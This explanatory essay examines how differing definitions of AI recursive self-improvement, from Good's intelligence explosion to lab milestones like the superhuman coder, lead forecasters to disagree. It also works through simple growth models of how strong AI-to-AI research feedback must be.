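# How definitions of AI self-improvement shape forecasts

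## What a forecast of AI self-improvement has to specify

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback process in which AI models help to make better AI models, which then help more. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. The idea was long confined to thought experiments, but by 2026 AI companies were using the term to describe their own daily work, and forecasters were predicting when it would happen.

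Dates for AI self-improvement vary widely. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, which implies that it was already under way, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, possibly a couple of months. Ege Erdil, who also works at Google DeepMind, had a median date of 2040 for "full automation", according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

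All of them could draw on much the same evidence. The most recent was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so believers and doubters outside the company were arguing from the same partial report. One of the doubters, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, interpreted it as showing progress on problems with checkable answers, which does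 not necessarily carry over to the other abilities that self-improvement requires.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, while Patel meant AI that equals the best of those scientists. Erdil's 2040 date is ambiguous because Patel's summary doesn't specify whether AI will have automated AI research or all work by then. The three statements could all be true. But forecasters also disagree on a question that Patel defined clearly, which is whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%.

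### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Building one takes computing power, algorithms, data and the work of researchers and engineers.

The work runs in a loop. Researchers pick an idea to test, such as a change to the model's structure or to the mix of text it learns from. Engineers write the code, try the idea on small models, and drop most ideas after seeing the results. The rest go into a large training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, until it predicts text well. In post-training, the model attempts tasks, and the training program reinforces whatever led to good answers. Staff then test the model, decide whether to release it, and start again with what they have learned.

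Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and to training that never fed directly into a public product. A researcher who codes ten times faster may therefore have to wait for chips to run experiments on.

Better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with less computation, so algorithmic efficiency is defined as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure cited in the same paper, the training computation needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that uses three times as much computation, with methods three times as efficient, has raised its effective compute ninefold.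 No one can tell from the finished model's test scores whether the gain came from more computation or better methods.

AI now contributes to several steps of this loop, some more than others. Coding changed first. The June 2026 article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written or co-written 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent (a model that carries out work in many steps, using software tools). The preparation of training tasks is changing too. Data companies hire experts in fields such as private equity to build mock workplaces, with files, spreadsheets and criteria for success, where models practise. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) points out that AI agents could speed up even the interviews with these experts.

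People still matter most in choosing what to try and in noticing when it has failed. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the research questions of unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at changing course when an approach was plainly failing. Yang, an AI researcher, told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI does not yet genuinely improve itself, because humans still decide which part of the code it should improve. But AI's role is growing fast. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The significance of that increase depends on what counts as leading.

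### Forecasts, definitions and thresholds

People can agree on all of this and still disagree on what to call it. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) fully expects models to be superhuman engineers of large chip systems within a few years. Lambert prefers to call this "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling", while acknowledging that some call it recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has written of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its present systems. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they say "we are not there yet". Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two researchers at METR, observe that everyone uses the term to mean some feedback from models to the making of models.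 People disagree about whether any such feedback is enough, or whether it must be explosive or free of human involvement.

A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and it is useful only if someone can later check whether the event happened. One common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% probability that recursive self-improvement will have begun by the end of 2027, and another gives 10%. If it has begun by then, they score 0.01 and 0.81 respectively, and if it hasn't, the scores are reversed. Recursive self-improvement in Kavukcuoglu's sense had already begun before 2027, but in Favaro and Clark's sense it may still not have begun by the end of that year. The choice of definition can therefore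 determine which forecaster scores better.

Forecasters need an operational definition, precise enough that two observers with the same facts would agree on whether events satisfy it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of this and related terms from nearly thirty publications, and few of them would meet that standard. Vernor Vinge's "Singularity" of 1993 arrives when people have to discard their existing models of the world because "a new reality rules", but nobody could say on which day that happened. Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of a "slow takeoff" is more precise. It requires world output to double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, which statisticians could check from published figures. Precise definitions can also differ in a useful way, because observers can tell which of them an event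 satisfies. Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in the world economy, while William Nordhaus placed the singularity at 20%, so a year of 25% growth would meet Nordhaus's standard but not Davidson's.

A precise definition can still be unsuitable for some purposes. These tests concern the world economy, but Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work. In that case, anyone watching world output would miss the rapid progress inside the companies.

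Wording also matters when a definition creates obligations. Under a company's safety framework, a capability threshold is a level of AI ability or effect that calls for stronger safeguards. Bad wording can make a forecast worthless, but in a threshold it leaves the company to judge for itself whether it must apply those safeguards. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, while METR researcher Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company appeared to have already crossed it.

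### The seven choices

Anyone who defines AI self-improvement precisely has to settle the seven points below. Leaving one open hands the decision to whoever reads the definition.

| | Choice | Example of a definition that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What to measure | Researchers' productivity, and not the share of code that AI writes |
| 2 | How large the change must be | Twice the earlier pace |
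| 3 | Against which baseline | The average pace of 2024 |
| 4 | For how long | At least six months in a row |
| 5 | Whether humans may remain | No human researcher takes part |
| 6 | Whether AI must be the cause | AI help, not extra chips, accounts for most of the gain |
| 7 | Whether expectation is enough | The company has already observed the change |

Forecasters and companies mostly measure one of four things. The simplest is the share of research tasks that AI carries out. Labour uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. The progress multiplier compares algorithmic progress with and without AI help, leaving out growth in computing power. The pace of capability progress includes gains from both better algorithms and more computing power. These measures can give very different numbers even within one company,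 so a headline writer can choose a large or a small one. At Anthropic in 2026, Claude wrote 80% of the code, staff informally reported a labour uplift of about 12, and METR found models improving about twice as fast as before. These figures are compatible. Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace requires speeding up researchers far more, perhaps tenfold, because their labour is only one of the inputs.

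The required size means little without a baseline, and people are careless about baselines. Anthropic's claim that its engineers ship eight times as much code uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline in Anthropic's own text, but the first quarter of 2023 in *RSI Is the New AGI*. The baseline for the METR finding also varies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the period of comparison as March 2024 to October 2025, Cotra gives it as the twelve months before October 2025, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives only "a year ago". These differences are harmless if progress was steady throughout, but if it was already speeding up, a later baseline makes the acceleration look smaller.

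A threshold of "twice the normal rate" is hard to apply because expert estimates of the normal rate differ by nearly that much. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms across the whole training process improve 3.5-fold a year, and another of tenfold. Because this growth compounds, doubling its pace means squaring the yearly factor. Doubling the lower rate would therefore give about 12-fold a year, not far above the higher estimate.

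A forecast has to specify how long an acceleration must last, because a definition with no minimum duration would count a single quarter of faster progress. An acceleration may not last if AI is very good at improving one part of the process but no help with another, because the slow part then sets the pace. Some parts also have a ceiling. In an example from the same paper, if the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on chips is at 50% of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, would say that recursive self-improvement had begun in earnest only if one could expect the acceleration to last for what would previously have been many years of progress.

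A forecast has to specify whether humans may remain in the research process, and this requires distinguishing what AI can do from what companies let it do. AI might match human researchers at equal cost while people stay in their jobs because of regulation or slow adoption. Cunningham and colleagues call this automatability, as distinct from automation. Acceleration can also begin while humans are still involved. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic, one of its criticisms was that the company's argument missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation. A definition that requires humans to be gone could therefore stay unmet through a great deal of change.

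A company that buys more chips, hires more people or pays for more training data will also improve its models faster, whatever its AI contributes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a modelling paper of September 2026, formally separates AI feedback from these other sources of progress. Its model uses a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1, and their effects die away when it is below 1. Progress can still be rapid with the number below 1 if baseline research productivity is high. That case counts as self-improvement under a definition based on speed alone, but not under one that requires AI to be the cause.

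Conversely, the number in the same model can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. That is a reason to count expectations, as Anthropic does. According to Cotra's summary, the company's threshold applies when it observes or expects the required pace. Waiting for observation would make the test easier to check, but the company might learn too late. Counting expectations gives earlier warning, but two observers with the same measurements can then disagree because they expect different things. An outsider forecasting when the company will cross its threshold also has to predict what the company will expect.

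## What counts as recursive self-improvement

### From Good's machine to the companies' usage

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described machines that design other machines. The designer and the better machine can be separate, and neither has to alter itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also reads Good as describing feedback in technological development, not a program that edits its own code. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. This assumes that greater intelligence brings a matching increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers made explicit in 2010 as the "proportionality thesis".

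Yudkowsky gave the term "recursive self-improvement" a narrower meaning. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. In 2008, as Lermen recalls in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Yudkowsky compared the process to "rewriting your own source code in RAM", or changing a program while it runs. People had improved their tools and methods for thousands of years with much the same brain, whereas such a program could also rewrite the part of itself that finds improvements. *SEQ RERUN: Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes Yudkowsky as expecting the process either to stall or to explode, with progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely.

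The wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* on LessWrong, a forum closely associated with Yudkowsky, defines the term as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. A program that learns to play better chess has improved itself, but the improvement is recursive only if the program has also become better at improving itself.

AI then developed differently. Lermen points out that present models have no special insight into how they work. If Yudkowsky's program detected that its working memory was too small for research, it would enlarge it directly. A present-day model might detect the same weakness but be unable to identify a fix, so it would have to curate data, adjust settings and run experiments, much as human researchers do.

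By 2026 AI companies were applying the term to this ordinary research. In May Anthropic published a research agenda that reported signs of AI speeding up AI research and development, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called "a process known as recursive self-improvement". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase spread widely on social media after Anthropic's June report. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed that OpenAI had published two pieces about "RSI" on one day, one of which didn't expand the acronym. Willison describes RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors", which doesn't require a system to rewrite itself.

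Cunningham's survey found that most terms in this field were coined once and never reused. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of a handful that spread and lasted long enough for their meanings to change, along with "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "explosive growth".

### Four meanings

*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum post, distinguishes a "hard" version from an "easy" one. In the hard version, a model changes its own structure, not just the values of its weights, and becomes more efficient while keeping the same memories and goals. In the easy version, GPT-5 trains GPT-6 from scratch. One reader replied that creating a new version of oneself and creating a successor sounded like the same thing, but the distinction matters for safety. Lermen thinks that an AI which understood how its own preferences were encoded might find them easier to preserve,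 while AIs that train successors would face the problem human developers have now, and each generation might drift further from the original goals. The forum post goes further and claims that the hard version poses no danger of misalignment. That seems too strong, since a system could misjudge its own edit or have bad goals to begin with.

The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement covers any way in which existing models help produce new ones. According to the METR note by Whitfill and Cunningham, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk both use the term this way. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a definition this broad could apply to almost any technology in human history. Their analysis of money broadens it further. A chatbot that does no research earns subscription revenue, which the company spends on chips to train a better chatbot. This kind of feedback is plainly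 happening already.

Some papers add conditions that exclude such cases. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a gain as recursive only if the system helps build a successor that can achieve another improvement of similar size with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that greater AI participation in research doesn't demonstrate a sustained process. On either account, Claude writing 80% of Anthropic's code is not enough to establish recursive self-improvement.

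A stricter definition depends on how strong the feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training computation. The METR note lists Lambert among those with a similar usage, who reserve "recursive self-improvement" for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

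Favaro and Clark's definition, in Anthropic's June report, requires full autonomy but does not specify a speed. The autonomy requirement still leaves some room for interpretation, because people can withdraw from some parts of research and stay in others. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* would call self-improvement autonomous if AI did much of the work "with limited human direction", provided that authors specify where humans remain involved. A lab that built its models with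 the same division of work as the Claude project might meet this definition, but it would not meet Favaro and Clark's.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, uses "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system autonomously designs its successor. In the "more prosaic" one, the productivity of AI labs shows a compounding speed-up. Clark gave the maximalist version a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and thought the prosaic version had already started at Anthropic, while admitting that the evidence wasn't conclusive. In their report, also from June, Clark and Favaro used the same data but applied the name only to the maximalist version, so they told readers that recursive self-improvement had not arrived.

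The data only partly support the prosaic claim. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code, an increase that began in 2025 and steepened in 2026, and this is evidence of a speed-up. To show that the speed-up compounds, Anthropic would also need evidence that the faster work had produced better models sooner.

Because of this kind of confusion, Cunningham and colleagues dropped "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, though they kept it in their title, and modeled the strength of the feedback instead. The term covers both ordinary tool use and a lab that runs without people, so it doesn't help METR forecast how capable AI systems will become. The economists also complain that writers conflate the different notions. Some treat full automation of AI research as enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and the economists cite Good's use of "unquestionably" as an example.

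### The strength of the feedback

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky began with Good's paragraph and asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much ability a mind gets back when it uses its abilities to build better minds.

The simplest way to answer is with a growth equation. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by algorithmic efficiency, and let *R* be research effort, in units chosen so that doubling *R* doubles the growth rate. Leaving out a constant that sets the unit of time, the growth rate *g* of software is

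g = R / Aᵈ

The number *d* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *d* is 1, each doubling of the software halves the growth that a given effort produces.

When humans do all the research, *R* rises only if the company hires. With AI researchers, *R* depends on *A*, because better software makes the AI researchers more capable and lets more of them run on the same chips. Suppose that R = Aᶠ, where *f* is the strength of the feedback. If *f* is 1, doubling the software doubles research effort. Substituting this into the first equation gives

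g = Aᶠ⁻ᵈ

Growth speeds up as software improves if *f* is greater than *d*, holds steady if they are equal, and fades if *f* is smaller. This is a simplified version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which builds on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is an elasticity above 1, meaning that a 1% rise in the level of software raises the amount of new improvement per month by more than 1%. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives the same threshold differently, and its reproduction number is *f*/*d* in the notation used here.

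Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power *f* − *d*. In the table, *d* is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Both values are illustrative.

| Feedback | Months for each successive doubling | Months for all five |
|---|---|---|
| None (f = 0) | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 372 |
| Weak (f = 0.5) | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 |
| At the threshold (f = 1) | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
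| Strong (f = 1.5) | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 |

Feedback makes a great difference even when it is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. With *f* at 0.5, software becomes 32 times as efficient in about 11 years instead of 31, even though progress is slowing down. The table partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that the process must stall or explode, because steady growth requires *f* and *d* to match exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. But fading growth can continue for a long time before it looks like a stall.

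In the strong case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. No real company will achieve this, because *f* and *d* are not constant. Better software stops increasing research effort once something else runs short, and *d* rises as the remaining ideas run out. The equation also ignores the delay before an improvement helps research, since the company must first build it into a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes this delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a small gain can grow by at most 50% in each such interval, however much research the company does in the meantime.

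A software intelligence explosion is the strong case with the stock of chips held fixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems could become dramatically more capable through software improvements alone. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) state the condition in terms of the returns to research, *r*. If doubling the number of researchers eventually doubles software efficiency, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2. In the notation above, *r* is 1/d. When AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers, so *f* is about 1 and the condition for acceleration becomes *r* > 1. Ho and Whitfill think that existing estimates of *r* rest on flawed data, while Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that today's feedback is below the threshold.

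Ho and Whitfill also describe the explosion as several years of AI progress compressed into a single year, and a scenario can fit this description without fitting the first. If a company in the table's weak case suddenly brings in AI researchers who multiply its research effort by ten, the first four doublings take 1.2, 1.7, 2.4 and 3.4 months. The company makes four doublings in under nine months, which would have taken four years at its old pace of one doubling a year. Yet *f* is still 0.5, and each doubling still takes longer than the one before. A forecaster should therefore say yes to this scenario if asked about years of progress compressed into one, but no if asked about *r* or *f*.

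The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. Holding chips fixed leaves out the use of revenue to buy more chips, and feedback that is too weak through software alone might be strong enough if those purchases were included. Rival labs raise a similar question, since they learn from one another's papers, tools and former employees. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that an industry can be above the threshold even when every lab in it is below. Suppose two identical labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains a further 0.4 from the other's. The number for the pair is 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

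### Three cases

The four meanings give different verdicts on the same events.

| Meaning | A model trims training cost by 1% | A lab's pace doubles once, then stays level | A fully automated lab is short of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system rewrites itself | No | Unknown | No |
| Any feedback | Yes | Yes, if AI caused the doubling | Yes |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Unknown | Not after the doubling | Not if the shortage keeps f below d |
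| AI designs its successor without people | No | Unknown | Yes |

Suppose a model finds a change to the training code that makes its successor 1% cheaper to train, and engineers adopt it. This small saving could still lead to self-sustaining acceleration, depending on what the successor does next. With *d* at 1, the lab would make 1.5% more improvement per month than before if feedback were strong (*f* = 1.5), and 0.5% more if it were weak (*f* = 0.5). No one could detect a difference that small in a real lab. An observer would have to estimate the feedback and the rising difficulty over many development cycles, because a single impressive discovery would provide very little evidence about either.

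The second lab goes from one doubling of software a year to two, and stays there. If its chips and staff stay the same, *f* must now equal *d*. Real labs keep adding both, so a level pace means the feedback is below the threshold and the new chips and staff are making up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind where AI helps with only some parts of model training. Clark's prosaic version requires a speed-up that compounds, so a single doubling of the pace would not meet it. But during the first few months, nobody could tell this lab from one starting a long acceleration.

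In the third lab, AI systems choose the research questions, run the experiments and train the next model. This satisfies Favaro and Clark's definition, and they expect available computing power to determine the pace of progress in such a world. Better software gives this lab more AI researchers, but they all share the same chips for their experiments, so research effort hardly rises. If *f* falls to 0.5 while *d* is 1, each doubling takes about 40% longer than the one before. The lab would then meet the definition of recursive self-improvement even though its progress was slowing.

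Progress can also accelerate without autonomy. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* divides the strength of the feedback, *f*, into two factors: the gain in research productivity that a better model could bring, and the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, checking and building the next model. For example, suppose a 1% improvement in software could raise research effort by 2% at each of two labs. The first lab has human staff who check the AI's results quickly and well, so it realizes three-quarters of the potential gain and *f* is 1.5. The second has no people, and so many of its AI's results fail evaluation that it realizes only a quarter of the gain and *f* is 0.5. If *d* is 1 at both labs, progress accelerates at the first and fades at the second.

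The staffed lab may not be able to keep this up. Favaro and Clark report that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can check it. If the AI's output keeps growing and the number of reviewers does not, a shrinking fraction of the potential gain will reach the next model. To keep accelerating, the lab would then have to automate the checking too, without letting its quality fall.

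## When AI replaces AI researchers

Many forecasters track AI self-improvement by when AI can do all of a lab's research, including the checking, leaving its researchers with no work, or by some milestone on the way there. Replacement seems easier to judge than the strength of a feedback loop, since a company either can manage without its researchers or can't, but definitions of it vary widely. They differ on whether AI must do only coding or all research, and on whether it must match the best human or an ordinary one. Several set no limit on cost.

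### From coders to researchers

The best-known milestones come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. One of its supplements, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), divides AI research into implementation and selection. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. Selection means coming up with ideas, deciding which to try and interpreting the results. Forecasters call skill at selection "research taste". Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master implementation first, because code is plentiful and a program can often check whether it works. Judging whether an experiment was worth running is much harder.

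A superhuman coder does only the first kind of work. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define it in *Timelines Forecast*, another supplement. With 5% of its computing budget, a company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in any of the human researchers' areas of expertise. Speed here means the time to finish a task, not how fast the agent writes or "thinks". Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first such system would have at least the research taste of a median researcher, but their definition doesn't require it.

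At a company with 400 research engineers, this means 12,000 agents, each doing in a day what takes the best engineer a month. *Takeoff Forecast* has nearly the same definition, but it counts agents against human "researchers" instead of research engineers. If the company employs 1,000 researchers, it would need 30,000 agents to meet this definition. The difference probably wouldn't change anyone's forecast much, but it shows that a definition full of numbers can still be ambiguous.

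In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, switched to an easier headline milestone, the automated coder. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Working alone in a present-day company with 5% of the computing power, the AI would have to be as productive as the company's human coders would be without any AI. The new milestone drops the earlier thirtyfold requirements and the comparison with the best engineer.

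The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) frames this as whether a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both versions compare AI alone with people alone, but their results could differ because a company would also consider salaries and the difficulty people might have maintaining a codebase largely written by AI. Either consideration could lead it to choose AI before AI was as productive as the staff.

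In its summer update, the AI Futures Project describes the superhuman coder, its older milestone, as "similar but somewhat stronger". "Somewhat" understates the difference in labour. The superhuman coder milestone requires 30 times as many coders, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer, which is at least 900 times the labour of a staff made up entirely of the best engineers. The gap in time may still be small. Lifland and Jurkovic separately estimated how long it would take to go from matching human cost and speed to meeting the thirtyfold requirements. Their medians were six to seven months at the 2024 pace of progress, while the professional forecasters they consulted said more than thirteen.

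A superhuman AI researcher can both write code and choose experiments. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland required it to do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents. Their December version drops these multipliers. It requires the AI to qualify as an automated coder and, using 1% of the company's computing power, to be as good at choosing experiments as a research staff whose members were all as skilled as its best researcher. Cunningham's survey of definitions mistakenly quotes the thirtyfold wording under the December model.

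AI may become superhuman at coding and research at about the same time. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, partly because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard to automate.

The next stage is the superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the top human researcher must be twice the top researcher's lead over the median one. The December model measures these leads in standard deviations of skill among the company's researchers. If the top researcher is 2.5 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 7.5 above it, a level that about one person in 30 trillion would reach. Although this definition is exact, nobody could check whether an AI meets it, because no company has that many researchers. The definition relies on imagining an unlimited supply of them, for instance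 from parallel Earths.

The April version used doublings of skill instead, but it describes the AI's lead over the top researcher inconsistently, both as "2 doublings more" than the top researcher's lead over the median and as twice that lead. These agree only if the top researcher is exactly four times as good as the median. If the top researcher is eight times as good, the AI must be 32 times as good as the top researcher under the first description and 64 times under the second.

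Later stages go beyond AI research. The December model's "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. It needn't do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. Artificial superintelligence must do the same 95% of jobs, and its lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

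### Replacing a whole company

Other definitions cover the company's whole research staff. In 2025 Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, described AI systems that could substitute for any remote research and development worker at the leading AI companies. They called these systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and did not specify a price or speed. A later Forethought paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, which Cunningham also quotes, defines ASARA much more strictly. A company must be able to replace each of its researchers with 30 "equally capable" AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person.

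For a company with 1,000 researchers, that means 30,000 systems with the thinking time of 900,000 people. This resembles the superhuman AI researcher of April 2025, with two differences. "Equally capable" means that each system only has to match the researcher it replaces, whereas *AI 2027* requires every copy to match the best researcher. Davidson and Houlden also measure how fast an AI thinks rather than how fast it finishes work. If a task takes six hours of thinking and 18 hours of waiting for an experiment to run, an AI that thinks 30 times as fast finishes in a little over 18 hours. The *AI 2027* definition, taken literally, would require it to finish in 48 minutes.

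Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, defines "no-human-involved AI R&D" as an AI system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Despite the name, the definition only concerns the system's ability, so a company could own such a system and still keep every researcher on staff. Clark doesn't specify how long the work may take, what it may cost, or how much better the successor must be. The word "plausibly" weakens the definition further, since people could agree on what a system has done and disagree about what it could plausibly do next.

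In May 2026, Clark thought that AI could automate perhaps all of AI engineering and an unclear share of AI research, but could not yet invent radically new ideas. Clark doubts that it needs to. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. In between, researchers enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. An uncreative AI could do this and still build a better successor, though more slowly than a creative one. The argument works for Clark's definition because that definition has no speed requirement, but it wouldn't show that AI could match a company's best researchers.

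Clark expected to see a model train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least below the frontier, where training is cheaper. Such a demonstration might not meet the definition either. In PostTrainBench, a test that Clark cites, AI agents fine-tune small open models to do better on benchmarks. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while versions tuned by the model companies' own staff scored 51%. Agents may well catch up, but even an agent with a perfect score would only have improved a model far smaller and weaker than the one it runs on, which is easier than building its own successor.

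OpenAI has expressed its goals as job titles. Clark quotes the company's aim of an "automated AI research intern by September of 2026". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that goal in October 2025, along with a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. An intern works on someone else's question under supervision, so the first goal doesn't involve replacing researchers. Under a generous definition of an intern, AI had already met that goal by the spring of 2026. One Anthropic employee described a project that Claude had done in a day or two with minimal help, and said that the same results from a junior colleague would have been mildly impressive. A stricter definition would require an intern to be dependable over a whole summer and to learn from its mistakes.

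The term "automated AI researcher" is even vaguer, since it could mean the equivalent of one competent researcher or a replacement for the whole staff. A system that did a median researcher's work at twice the cost would arguably qualify, but it would fail every thirtyfold test.

The table lists these milestones in order of difficulty, but the order is rough because the milestones have different requirements. For example, a slow and expensive AI might build its own successor before any AI could code 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

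| Milestone | Work AI must be able to do | Human standard | Quantity and speed | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Coding | The company's coders, without AI | Same total output | 5% |
| Superhuman coder | Coding | Best engineer | 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast | 5% |
| No-human-involved AI R&D | Everything needed to build a successor | None | None | No limit |
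| ASARA, first wording | Any remote research job | Whoever holds the job | None | No limit |
| Superhuman AI researcher, December 2025 | All research | Best researcher | Same as a staff of the best | 5% for coding, 1% for choosing experiments |
| ASARA, second wording | All research | Each present researcher | 30 systems per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast | No limit |
| Superhuman AI researcher, April 2025 | All research | Best researcher | 30 agents per researcher, each 30 times as fast | 5% |

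### Removing the people, or removing the AI

In April 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed considering how much output a whole sector would lose without its people, and how much it would lose without its machines, rather than comparing an AI with a particular kind of worker. Farming without tractors and other machinery would probably lose well over 90% of its yield. Farming without people would lose 100%, because no one would operate the tractors. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

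Cotra defines three milestones on this basis. A sector reaches adequacy when removing the people would reduce output by less than 100%, meaning the AI can make at least some progress alone. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy. A person paired with a chess program can avoid losing to another program by always playing the move their own program chooses, but the person contributes nothing.

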